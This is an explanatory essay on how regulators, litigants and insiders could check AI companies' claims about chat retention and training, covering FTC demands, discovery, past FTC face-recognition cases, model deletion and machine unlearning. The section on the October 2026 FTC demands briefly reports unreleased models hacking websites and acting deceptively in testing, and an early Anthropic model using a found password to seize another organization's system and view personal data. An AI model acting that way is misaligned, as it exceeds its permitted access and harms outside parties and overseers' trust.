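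The set of 78 million chats is more worrying for users because a program that deletes chats by account might miss a de-identified copy. But the publishers don't claim that the set contains chats people had deleted, and OpenAI's policy lets it keep some de-identified chats from users who allow training. To find out whether OpenAI broke its promise, an investigator would have to establish when OpenAI made the copy, whose chats it contained, and whether anyone could still link them to an account.

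OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The sanctions motion still appears to be undecided. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the two sides have also asked Stein to rule without a trial on whether training on copyrighted work is lawful, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November.

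### Zero data retention

OpenAI offers some business customers a zero data retention agreement, under which it says it never logs what they send through its API or what the model returns. A model still has to hold a prompt in memory while it answers, so the promise must mean that OpenAI doesn't write the text to lasting storage, which would leave nothing to delete later. OpenAI says this is why the preservation order didn't affect these customers.

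The promise is narrower than its name suggests. It applies only to customers whose contracts have been amended to include it, and only to certain endpoints, the separate addresses to which software sends different kinds of request. A customer with the amendment could therefore still send some data through an endpoint that the promise doesn't cover.

The agreement also binds only OpenAI. Even if a therapy app uses a zero-retention endpoint, the app's developer can still store every conversation. A developer that advertises "zero data retention" because its AI provider offers it, while keeping the chats itself, would be making a deceptive claim.

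In its answers about the preservation order, OpenAI lists no exceptions for safety checks or legal demands and names no outside firm that verifies the promise. A customer should check the contract for such exceptions and for outside verification, and ask whether OpenAI may keep requests that its safety software flags and whether the promise covers uploaded files and error reports. The customer should also ask whether it or an independent auditor may inspect the systems, because otherwise it must rely on OpenAI's word.

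Even with that right, an inspector would have no deletion logs to read, because OpenAI shouldn't have stored anything. The inspector would need to examine the code and settings that control logging, and the history of changes to them, then send marked requests and search the storage for them. It would help to make some of those requests fail, since software often saves extra detail when something goes wrong.

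## Obtaining internal records

An investigator who wants a deletion log or the contents of a training set has to get them from the developer or from someone who works with it. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, or order companies to take part in a market study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. A plaintiff can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. An employee or contractor can tell a regulator or reporter what they have seen.

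| Route | Who can use it | What starts it | What it reaches | How a company can resist | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand | The FTC (many state attorneys general have a similar power) | A possible violation | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | Negotiate, petition the commissioners, refuse and fight in court | Usually nothing before a complaint, unless the company discloses or challenges the demand |
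| Section 6(b) order | The FTC | A decision to study an industry | Written answers and supporting documents | Negotiate or petition; a company that ignores the order risks daily fines | A report, which may not name who did what |
| Discovery | Either side in a lawsuit | A lawsuit, usually one that survives early attempts to dismiss it | Relevant documents, data and testimony | Seek dismissal or arbitration, object to requests | Court filings, though much of the evidence stays confidential |
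| Insider | An employee or contractor | That person's decision | Whatever that person can see | Confidentiality agreements, limits on access, dismissal | Whatever a reporter or agency publishes |

### Civil investigative demands

The FTC can send a demand to anyone who may have relevant information, not only the company it suspects. In a case about a chatbot, it could question the firm that supplies human reviewers or the cloud company that stores the backups. Before a demand is sent, the commissioners approve a resolution describing the subject of the inquiry, and one of them signs the demand. In November 2023 they approved a ten-year resolution for products that use AI, so staff wouldn't need a new vote for every AI company.

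The FTC doesn't need proof of a violation before it asks for records. This helps with claims about training, where outsiders rarely have any.

The FTC would learn more from specific questions than from general ones. If it asks whether a developer honors opt-outs, the developer's lawyers will write that it does. The FTC could instead name a training run and ask for the code that selected the chats, the dates on which that code checked each user's setting, and the number of selected chats from people who had opted out. It could then question under oath the engineer who wrote the code. If the code checked settings once a month, someone who opted out the day after a check could have four more weeks of chats selected, and the engineer might know whether anyone had noticed.

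The company's research on its own users is worth requesting too, such as any tests Anthropic ran on its 2025 choice screen before showing it to everyone.

A company that objects must first discuss the demand with FTC staff, who often agree to narrow it or allow more time. It can then petition the commissioners to limit or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. If it loses and still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, as it did with Match, the owner of OkCupid. Courts usually enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority and the request is reasonably specific and relevant, so refusing mostly just delays compliance.

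The FTC tells recipients of its demands to suspend any routine destruction of relevant records, which should keep logs from being deleted during a dispute. But a demand about deletion practices could then lead a developer to keep chats it had promised to delete, much as the court's preservation order did at OpenAI.

The public usually learns little at this stage. Material that a company hands over is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, though a petition to cancel a demand is normally public. The public learned of an earlier demand to OpenAI in July 2023 because the Washington Post obtained a copy. In the 20-page document, the FTC asked how OpenAI trained its models and handled personal data, among many other things. No complaint appears to have followed.

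### The October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic new demands for documents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards, after several cases in which unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively in testing. It also asked for marketing materials and documents on the companies' privacy policies.

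*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's probe centers on the potential dangers of the companies' technology. The probe began earlier in the year, and an FTC official confirmed it in September. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic's own description of the FTC's demand puts more emphasis on privacy. The company's IPO prospectus said the demand covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Companies selling shares to the public must tell investors about significant legal risks, so a prospectus can reveal details of an investigation that the FTC would not disclose. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to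 Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

In a deception case, the privacy and marketing documents would mostly show what the companies claimed. The final policies are already public. Drafts and internal e-mails about them could be more revealing, for example if an engineer had warned that a sentence about opt-outs was untrue. But the FTC would still need records of the training data to prove the breach, and the press reports don't mention a request for those.

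One of the incidents did involve personal data. Anthropic disclosed that an early version of a model found a password during an evaluation, used it to take control of another organization's system, and viewed one person's data there. That is a serious security failure, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic broke a promise about its own users' chats.

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company pitched its shares to investors. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC also plans to send demands to other AI organizations. No charges appear to have followed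 by early December. Engineers are more likely than executives to know whether a company kept a promise, though executives may be able to explain why the company made it.

Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. It also expected to remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny, which suggests it might resist by claiming retaliation. In August 2025 a federal judge provisionally blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a group that monitors the press, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's speech. Anthropic would probably find that argument harder to win, because the FTC can point to incidents the company itself disclosed.

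### The chatbot study

Section 6(b) lets the FTC make companies answer written questions about their business even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it opened a study of chatbots that act as companions and sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet (which owns Google), Character Technologies, Meta, Instagram (which Meta owns), OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The study is mainly about the effects of these chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell users and parents. It also asked two questions directly relevant to data-use claims, namely how the companies process what users type and how they use or share personal information from conversations.

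The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that such studies usually take about five years. He said the agency had chosen the companies "very selectively" to avoid describing an industry that had since changed. The FTC also generally needs White House clearance to put the same questions to ten or more companies, which is another reason to keep the number small. Ferguson expects to publish the report in 2027. He said the companies were cooperating and data had begun to arrive.

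An FTC report on companies' data practices may not identify which company does what. In late 2020 the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to explain their data practices, and in September 2024 it reported that some did not delete all of a user's data on request. The report mostly described the companies as a group, so readers generally couldn't tell whose users were affected.

The FTC's staff know who gave which answer and can follow up with a civil investigative demand. Ferguson also said the study would show what consumers expect from chatbots, which would help the agency judge whether companies' claims about them are false. That could be especially useful for implied claims.

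However, the companies write the answers themselves and can't report faults they haven't found. If the FTC had sent such questions to Amazon in 2017, the company might honestly have answered that deleting location data removed it everywhere, because it hadn't yet found the surviving copies.

In the June interview, Ferguson said, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." By October, before the study's report was out, the FTC was demanding documents from OpenAI, one of the companies in the study. This is consistent with his position, because the FTC can investigate a company without bringing a case.

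### Discovery and the LinkedIn suit

Discovery can yield more detail than a market study. Each side can request relevant documents, written answers and testimony, if the burden is proportionate to the stakes. Federal rules also allow each side to inspect and test the other's data. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers search its training data on machines it controlled. A user who claimed that OpenAI had trained on opted-out chats could ask for a similar search.

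Reaching discovery can be difficult. A complaint has to contain enough facts to make its allegations plausible, and a judge may pause discovery while deciding whether to dismiss the case. For a claim about training, the most useful facts are often in records the plaintiff can't yet see. A positive canary test on an opted-out account would help make the allegations plausible without those records. Some companies' terms also require customers to use private arbitration, where discovery is usually narrower.

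Once discovery begins, a company can object that a request is irrelevant or too burdensome, or ask the judge to limit who sees the material. It may also appeal to the public, as OpenAI did in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) over the request for 20 million chats.

In January 2025 Alessandro De La Torre, a LinkedIn Premium subscriber, filed a proposed class action in California alleging that LinkedIn had disclosed Premium customers' private messages to other companies for training AI models. The suit ended before he obtained any internal records.

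The complaint relied on public changes. LinkedIn had added a data-sharing setting in August 2024, and in September it revised its privacy policy to say that it could use personal data to train AI. Its FAQ said that opting out wouldn't affect training already done. These changes suggested that LinkedIn had trained on some members' data before telling them clearly, but not that the data included private messages.

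LinkedIn denied the allegation, and De La Torre withdrew the suit nine days after filing it. His lawyer said the company had shown them evidence that it had not used private messages to train AI.

This was a quick and cheap way to get an answer. LinkedIn supplied inside evidence without a court order, and it persuaded lawyers with a financial interest in continuing the suit. But LinkedIn didn't publish the evidence, so other customers have to rely on the word of a lawyer who saw it. No judge examined it either, because De La Torre withdrew the suit before a ruling.

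A chatbot developer might find it harder to end a case over a training opt-out this way. A company that never trains on messages may be able to show that its message database isn't connected to its training system. A developer that trains on some users' chats has such a connection, so it would have to show that its filter removed the chats of everyone who had opted out.

### Project Lily and insiders

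Insiders can expose practices that an investigator wouldn't know to ask about. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) reported that people were reading ChatGPT users' chats to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. Its evidence was leaked internal documents and real prompts.

*Project Lily* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that hundreds of outside contractors rate and criticize ChatGPT's answers, sometimes after reading a whole conversation. Their work is partly meant to make ChatGPT flatter users less and present itself less like a human. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal data before they see a chat, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

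Later that month two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. According to Law360, they allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

The plaintiffs have a better starting point than De La Torre did, since OpenAI doesn't dispute that contractors read chats. But OpenAI may have disclosed this. King and colleagues found human review mentioned in OpenAI's 2025 policies, and Cornelißen points out that people routinely rate answers when a company trains a language model. OpenAI's admission about sensitive details also doesn't contradict its published statement that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data.

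The plaintiffs would therefore have to rely on the overall impression. They could argue that many people who read about "improving our models" imagine software processing their chats, not a contractor reading about their marriage. The FTC could make the same argument under Section 5.

The documents would be much more damaging if they showed that contractors read chats from users who had opted out of training. Even then, OpenAI might answer that it had promised only not to train on those chats. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes the purpose of the reviews as "model evaluation", which needn't involve training. But if OpenAI uses a contractor's ratings of a chat to adjust the model, most people would call that training on the chat. An investigator should therefore ask how OpenAI uses the ratings. The leak makes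 this easier, because the investigator can now refer to Project Lily by name in a demand for records.

An insider usually sees only part of the system. A contractor who rates anonymized chats probably can't tell which users had opted out. An engineer who maintains the opt-out filter could tell, but few people do that job, and the company might easily guess which of them had talked.

Senior insiders may know more. In July 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, sent a complaint to the FTC and other authorities. He alleged, among other things, that Twitter did not reliably delete the data of people who closed their accounts, in some cases because it had lost track of the data. Twitter disputed his allegations.

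The law gives more protection to people who go to the authorities than to people who go to the press. A federal statute gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California also bars employers from retaliating against employees who report suspected violations to a government agency. Neither protection generally covers giving documents to a reporter. Whoever leaked the Project Lily documents probably took a greater legal risk than they would have by sending them to the FTC, but the agency might have kept the documents confidential for years.

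## Cases over data used to build models, and the orders that ended them

Four past FTC cases come closest to a dispute over training AI on chats. They concern pictures of people instead of text, and three involve face recognition. All four companies settled without a trial, so the accounts below are mostly the FTC's allegations.

### Everalbum

Everalbum ran an app called Ever, where people stored their photos and videos. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the people in them. The software turned each face into an embedding, a list of numbers describing the face, and treated two faces with similar numbers as the same person.

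In 2018 Everalbum told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on. This was untrue for most users, because only those in Illinois, Texas, Washington State and the European Union had that choice. For everyone else the feature was on by default, and they couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also said it would delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it kept them indefinitely, according to the Harvard JOLT Digest, a law journal's online supplement.

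Meanwhile, the company was extracting millions of faces from users' photos and combining them with public collections to train face recognition software, which it sold to other organizations. NBC News exposed this in May 2019. The company advertised the software to businesses on a separate public website, but the app's privacy policy didn't tell users about this use of their photos until after the reporters asked about it.

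The FTC charged Everalbum with deceiving users about their choice over face recognition and about deletion. It didn't allege that Everalbum had broken a promise not to train on photos, and Everalbum had apparently never made one. But the 2021 order covered the training too. Everalbum had to delete the pictures from deactivated accounts, the face data of users who hadn't agreed to face recognition, and every model or algorithm it had built even partly from users' biometric information (measurements of the body, such as face embeddings). The company also had to get a user's express consent before training face recognition on that person's data again.

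The FTC's order to destroy the old models probably hurt the company less than it might seem, because the company, by then called Paravision, already had a replacement. It had closed the app in August 2020, and it said that a model it released the following month used no data from Ever's users.

### Ring

Ring, which Amazon owns, sells doorbells and home cameras that store video on its servers. The FTC alleged in 2023 that for years every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's recordings, whether or not their work required it. One employee watched thousands of videos from cameras women had put in private places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring also used customers' videos to develop algorithms, and people watched some of them as part of that work.

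It would have been hard to show that Ring had lied about this, because its terms allowed it to use recordings to improve and develop its products. The FTC therefore charged this conduct as unfair. In its view, a permission buried in long legal documents wasn't consent, and customers couldn't avoid an injury they didn't know about. The FTC also charged Ring with deception over its security claims, after intruders had broken into tens of thousands of accounts.

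News reports in late 2018 and early 2019 had described the contractors' access. The worst details must have come largely from Ring's own records and staff, since customers cannot tell who has watched their videos. Ring disputed the allegations and said it had fixed the problems long before the FTC began its inquiry.

Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds. It had to delete customers' videos and face data from before 2018, along with any models and algorithms derived from those videos. It also had to run a privacy program that an outside assessor would check.

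For AI developers, the case means that a policy saying the company "may" use data is not a complete defense. But most of the injury came from people watching intimate recordings, and it is much harder to identify a customer's injury when only software processes a video. The case is therefore a better precedent against letting contractors read users' chats than against training on them.

### IntelliVision

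IntelliVision sold face recognition software to other businesses, including makers of home security systems. It advertised that it had trained the software on millions of faces from around the world and that the software had no racial or gender bias. According to the FTC's December 2024 complaint, IntelliVision had used images of only about 100,000 people and then generated altered versions of those images.

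IntelliVision is the only one of the four cases in which the FTC charged that a statement about the training data was itself false. A reasonable buyer would take "millions of faces" to mean millions of people, though the company could perhaps have argued that it had millions of pictures of faces, counting the altered ones. The number of people matters because software trained on more people's faces should work better on someone new. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, wrote that a company that leaves a word such as "bias" undefined must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of it.

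The FTC could check IntelliVision's accuracy claims against the face recognition tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, and the results didn't support them. But only the company's records could show how many people were in the training images.

IntelliVision paid nothing and kept its software. The order bans it from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or how well it works for different groups, and requires proper testing before it makes claims about either. Model deletion would have made little sense, because the FTC didn't allege that IntelliVision had obtained the images wrongfully.

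IntelliVision told buyers that its training set contained people who weren't in it. A chatbot developer that trained on opted-out users' chats after promising not to would also have misstated the contents of its training set. The FTC could prove either statement false by examining the company's training set.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

In 2014, the AI company Clarifai was building face recognition software and needed pictures. Its founder, Matthew Zeiler, wrote to a founder of the dating service OkCupid that the service must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. That September, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with information on the users' location and demographics.

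OkCupid said in its privacy policy that it shared personal information only with certain recipients, such as service providers, business partners and related companies, unless it first told users and let them opt out. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that Clarifai was none of these and that OkCupid never told users about the sharing. Clarifai had paid nothing for the photos and done no work for OkCupid, and the two had signed no agreement on how Clarifai could use them. These facts weaken any argument that Clarifai was a "business partner", although the term is loose and OkCupid's founders owned part of the company.

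Users had no way to discover this because the photos never passed through their phones on the way to Clarifai. A New York Times article revealed the transfer in 2019. The complaint alleges that executives at OkCupid and its owner, Match, prepared a statement for the newspaper that obscured what had happened. OkCupid then told users who asked that any implication it had released their information was "false".

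The FTC included these denials in its account of the deception. They may have mattered legally, because Section 13(b) is meant for companies that are breaking the law or about to break it. A company that spent years denying a 2014 transfer fits that description better than one that only made the transfer. A developer that falsely denies a leak could likewise turn an old violation into a current one.

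#### The fight over documents

The FTC sent Match a civil investigative demand in March 2020. In its court petition, the FTC said Match withheld nearly every relevant internal communication (National Law Review, 2022). Match cited attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, and a related protection for documents that lawyers prepare for litigation.

The FTC asked a federal court in May 2022 to enforce the demand. Match asked to keep the proceedings secret, according to Biometric Update's *Match.com wants FTC court proceedings over users’ biometric data privacy kept quiet*. It also asked for discovery to prove its claim that the FTC had improper motives. A magistrate judge rejected both requests in 2023, according to Mealey's *Match Group’s Discovery, Seal Motions Denied In FTC Enforcement Action* (2023).

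In June 2025 the court granted the FTC's petition in part and denied it in part. The FTC later called this "successful enforcement" and accused the companies of trying to obstruct its investigation. The companies settled within nine months of the ruling.

More than eleven years passed between the transfer and the settlement. The transfer stayed secret for almost five of those years, and the court fight took another three. Delay can be valuable to a company, even if it is all the company gains by resisting a demand. By 2025 face recognition had advanced so far that models from 2014 were probably worth little.

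The fight also suggests that an investigator should ask for technical records first. Privilege can protect an e-mail asking a lawyer how to answer a reporter, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts or ordinary business records. A server's record of three million photos being copied would be much harder to withhold. An AI developer would struggle to claim privilege over the code that selects chats for training, or over its logs.

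#### A case about sharing

The complaint's single count alleges that OkCupid deceived users about whom it shared their data with, not that training on the photos was unlawful. If OkCupid had kept the photos and built its own face recognition software, it would not have broken the promise the FTC relied on. This limits the case as a precedent for chatbots, because a developer that trains its own model on users' chats isn't sharing those chats with anyone.

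The FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing either. Clarifai had made no promise to OkCupid's users that it could have broken. An OkCupid user sued Clarifai under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting face data, but a federal court there found that it had no jurisdiction over the company. The National Law Review reports that Clarifai had made only two sales in Illinois, totaling seven cents.

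Even so, Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7, 2026 that it had deleted the photos, according to Reuters. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It didn't tell Reuters how many models there had been or how long it had used them. The proposed order against OkCupid didn't require the deletions or the certification.

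Trahan said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place", while an FTC spokesperson called the issue baseless and accused Democrats of inventing it. Reuters notes that the FTC had no authority to impose penalties for these violations, but that doesn't explain why the settlement contained so little else. In 1999 the FTC required GeoCities to ask outsiders to delete the data they had received from it. The FTC could have sought the same from OkCupid, and could also have required it to notify the people whose photos it had given away.

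On March 30, 2026, the companies and the FTC asked a federal court in Dallas to approve the settlement in the FTC's *Joint Motion to Enter Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). The FTC listed the case as pending in April, and the judge had not approved the order as of early May, though that may have changed since.

### What the orders require

The table compares the main terms.

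| | Everalbum (2021) | Ring (2023) | IntelliVision (2024) | OkCupid and Match (2026, proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on misrepresentation | Yes, on privacy and face recognition | Yes, on privacy and security | Yes, on accuracy and bias | Yes, on data practices and privacy controls |
| Consent | Express consent before training face recognition on a user's data | A privacy program must restrict who can watch videos | None | None |
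| Notice | A clear explanation when asking for consent | Tell customers about the FTC's case | None | None to users |
| Deletion of data | Pictures from deactivated accounts; face data of users who hadn't consented | Videos and face data from before 2018 | None | None |
| Deletion of models | All those built even partly from users' biometric information | Those derived from the videos it had to delete | None | None; Clarifai says it deleted its models |
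| Money | None | $5.8 million for refunds | None | None |
| Duration | 20 years | Privacy program for 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |

The OkCupid terms come from the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). It bans false statements about why the companies use data, so a false promise not to train on users' photos would violate it. However, the order applies only to OkCupid and any dating service that replaces it, and Match runs about 45 dating services. The same false promise from Tinder, another Match service, could be illegal without violating this order.

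OkCupid and Match must also report on their compliance under oath after a year and keep certain records for ten years. The FTC can question their staff and can pose as a customer, but no outside assessor would check what happens to the data. *FTC OkCupid Settlement*, an analysis by the law firm Venable, notes that many earlier privacy orders required a company to set up a privacy program and this one doesn't. Venable counts the case as the first privacy case under Section 5 since Ferguson became chairman, and suggests that the agency may be tailoring its settlements in a way earlier commissions did not.

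Another firm's analysis, ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, contrasts the OkCupid/Match case with Biden-era actions that expanded the concept of unfairness. If that reading is right, the Ring theory is less useful for now, and a developer's exact words matter more.

ArentFox Schiff advises companies to avoid phrases such as "we never" unless they are sure the statement is true and will stay true until they next update their policy. The advice is sensible, but it shows a weakness in relying on deception law alone. A company can lower its risk either by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them, and making fewer is often cheaper.

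### The case for deleting models

Lawyers sometimes call model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement", after the legal term for making a wrongdoer give up its gains. The FTC first ordered model deletion in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The company was bankrupt and didn't contest the case.

The argument for ordering a company to delete its model as well as its data is that it may no longer need the photos once it has trained the model on them. An order to delete only the photos would let it keep the product. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner at the time of the Everalbum settlement, said that the company was forfeiting the fruits of its deception, and that earlier settlements had let companies keep technology built from wrongly obtained data.

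Requiring a company to delete its model can also deter others, which matters because a first deception usually brings no fine. Without that risk, a company might reasonably expect to train now, settle later and keep the model. Deleting the model can protect privacy too, because the model might otherwise still reproduce passages from the deleted data.

In 2022 the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, obtained the remedy in a children's privacy case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers. WW ran Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that WW had collected children's personal information without properly notifying parents and getting their consent, and had kept it too long. WW agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, delete the information, and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

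The government didn't publicly identify any particular algorithm that WW had to destroy, so it is hard to say how much the requirement hurt the company. The effect is similarly hard to judge in most of these cases. Paravision had a replacement ready, Clarifai's models probably dated from early in its history, and Ring's order covered videos more than five years old. The FTC has shown that companies will agree to delete models, but as far as the public record shows, it has not yet made one give up a model that its business depended on.

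That may be partly because companies would fight such an order. In 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) doesn't allow the FTC to recover money from wrongdoers. A developer could argue that taking away a valuable model is the same remedy in another form. The FTC would answer that it is seeking an injunction, which Section 13(b) allows, to stop the company from using data it obtained by deception. That answer seems stronger where a model depends heavily on the data and weaker where the data made almost no difference, because then destroying the model looks more like a punishment. No court appears to have decided the question in a contested case.

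### A small share of a large model

Everalbum's software did one job, and users' faces were a major ingredient in it. A general-purpose chatbot is very different. Take a faulty filter that lets chats from 100,000 opted-out users into a training set, at 2,000 tokens each. That makes 200 million tokens. If the developer trained the model on 20 trillion tokens in all, the share is

200 million / 20 trillion = 0.001%

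The Everalbum order covered any model built "in part" from the data. The same rule would require destroying the whole chatbot here, including what it had learned from the other 99.999% of its training data. Millions of people and businesses that had done nothing wrong might lose a service they relied on, including the people whose chats had leaked into the training set, some of whom would presumably rather keep the chatbot.

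But the percentage can mislead, because it depends on the stage of training at which the data was used. If the developer used the chats only for fine-tuning, on a dataset of two billion tokens, they would make up 10% of that dataset. They might have had a noticeable effect on how the chatbot answers people, even though they were a tiny part of all its training data. An investigator should therefore ask what the data contributed to the model, as well as how much data was used.

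The data's small share of the training set is also a poor excuse if the developer acted on purpose. Any one user's contribution to a large model is negligible, so a developer that ignored every opt-out could make the same argument about each user. If that argument always defeated model deletion, the remedy would apply to small companies with narrow products and never to the largest developers.

It is often unclear which models an order covers. A developer might use one model's answers to train the next, or start a new model from a saved copy of an old one. The opted-out users' data would then have influenced the new model indirectly, and the words "in part" could arguably cover it. If the developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can delete its own copy but not the copies others have downloaded.

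An order could avoid some of this confusion by naming the training runs it covers and stating whether it also covers models derived from them. The developer would need good records of which data went into which model. But a company that expects such orders may be tempted to keep worse records so the data can't be traced. To discourage this, an order could require the developer to treat a model as affected unless the developer can show otherwise.

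### Retraining instead

The most dependable alternative to shutting a model down is retraining it from a copy saved before the data went in. The cost depends on when the developer added the data. Suppose the initial training took 90% of the computing power and everything afterwards took 10%. If the developer used the chats only in fine-tuning, repeating the work from there would cost about a tenth as much as training from scratch, plus the cost of testing the new version. If the developer used them in the initial training, the cost could be many times higher.

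Retraining can be cheaper still if it coincides with a planned model replacement. Leading developers replace their main models often, so an order could let a developer keep using the affected model until a fixed date and require the next one to exclude the data. The developer would delete the old model when the new one was ready. This would spare customers a sudden shutdown but let the developer profit from the data for some months more. Without a firm date, the developer could keep using the old model indefinitely.

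The Amazon Alexa order is more lenient, since it lets Amazon keep models it made before it processed a deletion request. That is reasonable when a user agreed to training and later changed their mind, but it seems too generous to a developer that trained on data it had promised not to use.

### Machine unlearning

Researchers have tried to avoid the cost of retraining through machine unlearning, which means changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The usual standard is a comparison with retraining. Training involves random choices, so even two honest runs on the same data produce different models. The unlearned model therefore has to be one that retraining could just as easily have produced. For any set S of possible models, the definition requires

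Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. Here ε and δ are small numbers that set how much difference is acceptable. If both are zero, the two procedures produce exactly the same range of models with the same probabilities, and the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, then no test of the finished model could give any particular result more than about 11% more often after unlearning than after retraining.

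A developer can prepare for exact unlearning by splitting the training data into, say, ten parts, training a separate small model on each, and combining their answers. To remove one person's data, it retrains only the small model trained on that data, which takes roughly a tenth of the computation needed to retrain all ten. This works well for an occasional request. It would hardly help with the faulty filter, because the chats of 100,000 people would almost certainly be spread over all ten parts. Ten small models also tend to perform worse than one large model, so a developer of a leading chatbot has little reason to build one this way.

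The methods that need less computing start with an ordinary model and adjust its parameters. A simple form of unlearning runs training in reverse to raise the loss on the unwanted chats, while further training on other text protects the model's general abilities. This takes far less computing than retraining, but for large language models nobody can yet show that it meets the definition above at a useful level.

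Adjusting the model too little leaves traces of the removed chats, and adjusting it too much makes the loss on them unnaturally high, which is also a sign that the model once trained on them. The method may also hide a text without erasing it. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material by training the altered model a little further, sometimes on text only loosely related to that material.

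An order that relied on unlearning would need a way to check that the unlearning had worked. This is nearly impossible for a single chat, because its original trace in the model was so faint that finding none afterwards means little. A large group of chats is easier to test with a close reference model, and an investigator with access to the developer's saved copies of its model might have one.

The faulty filter created a comparison group, because it let through the chats of 1% of opted-out users and correctly excluded the rest. If the fault struck at random, the two groups should be alike except in whether the model trained on them. An investigator could take a copy of the model saved before the chats entered training and measure how much the loss on each group had changed since then. A larger drop for the chats that got through would be a sign of training, and successful unlearning should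 remove the difference between the groups.

Even if this test gives an average of zero, the model could still have memorized a few chats word for word, so the investigator should also try to extract the most distinctive ones. The developer would also have to keep the chats for the test, including those that people had asked it to delete. It would be better to use only chats that the developer was entitled to keep anyway, even if that left a smaller sample.

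Unlearning is useful as a temporary measure, to reduce the chance that a chatbot repeats someone's words while the developer prepares a replacement model. It shouldn't be the final remedy for a broken promise, because even if it worked perfectly, it would cost the developer little and so do little to deter future broken promises.

If chats accidentally leaked into a large model's training data, a proportionate order would require the developer to delete them from its training sets, tell the people affected, and replace the model by a fixed date with one trained without the leaked chats. If the developer knowingly ignored opt-outs, or its product depended on the data as Everalbum's did, the FTC would have a good argument for taking the model out of use immediately.

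## Who can bring a case, and how far past orders bind

A developer facing an order to delete its model could make a good legal argument from the fact that it never signed the Everalbum or Ring settlement. A consent order binds only the company that agreed to it, and because the two sides settled, nobody had to decide whether the FTC was right about the law. In a 1961 antitrust case against the chemical company du Pont, the Supreme Court wrote that negotiated orders arise in such different circumstances that lawyers can't persuasively cite them in litigation.

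Companies study these orders anyway. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that FTC settlements work much like common law, which judges build up case by case by following earlier rulings. About fifteen years of privacy cases had produced hardly any court rulings, so lawyers read the complaints and orders to learn what the agency would tolerate. Solove and Hartzog found the FTC fairly consistent and thought it had moved gradually from enforcing companies' exact promises to protecting what consumers reasonably expect. Lawyers still read settlements this way. The law firms Venable and ArentFox Schiff, for example, both drew lessons from the OkCupid settlement for companies it doesn't bind.

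Critics such as Gus Hurwitz, in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016), reply that FTC settlements only superficially resemble common law. A judge hears both sides, gives reasons, and has to follow earlier rulings or explain why they don't apply. The FTC chooses its cases and writes the complaints, and when a company settles, the FTC never has to answer the company's defense. Companies also settle for reasons unrelated to the law, such as the cost of a trial.

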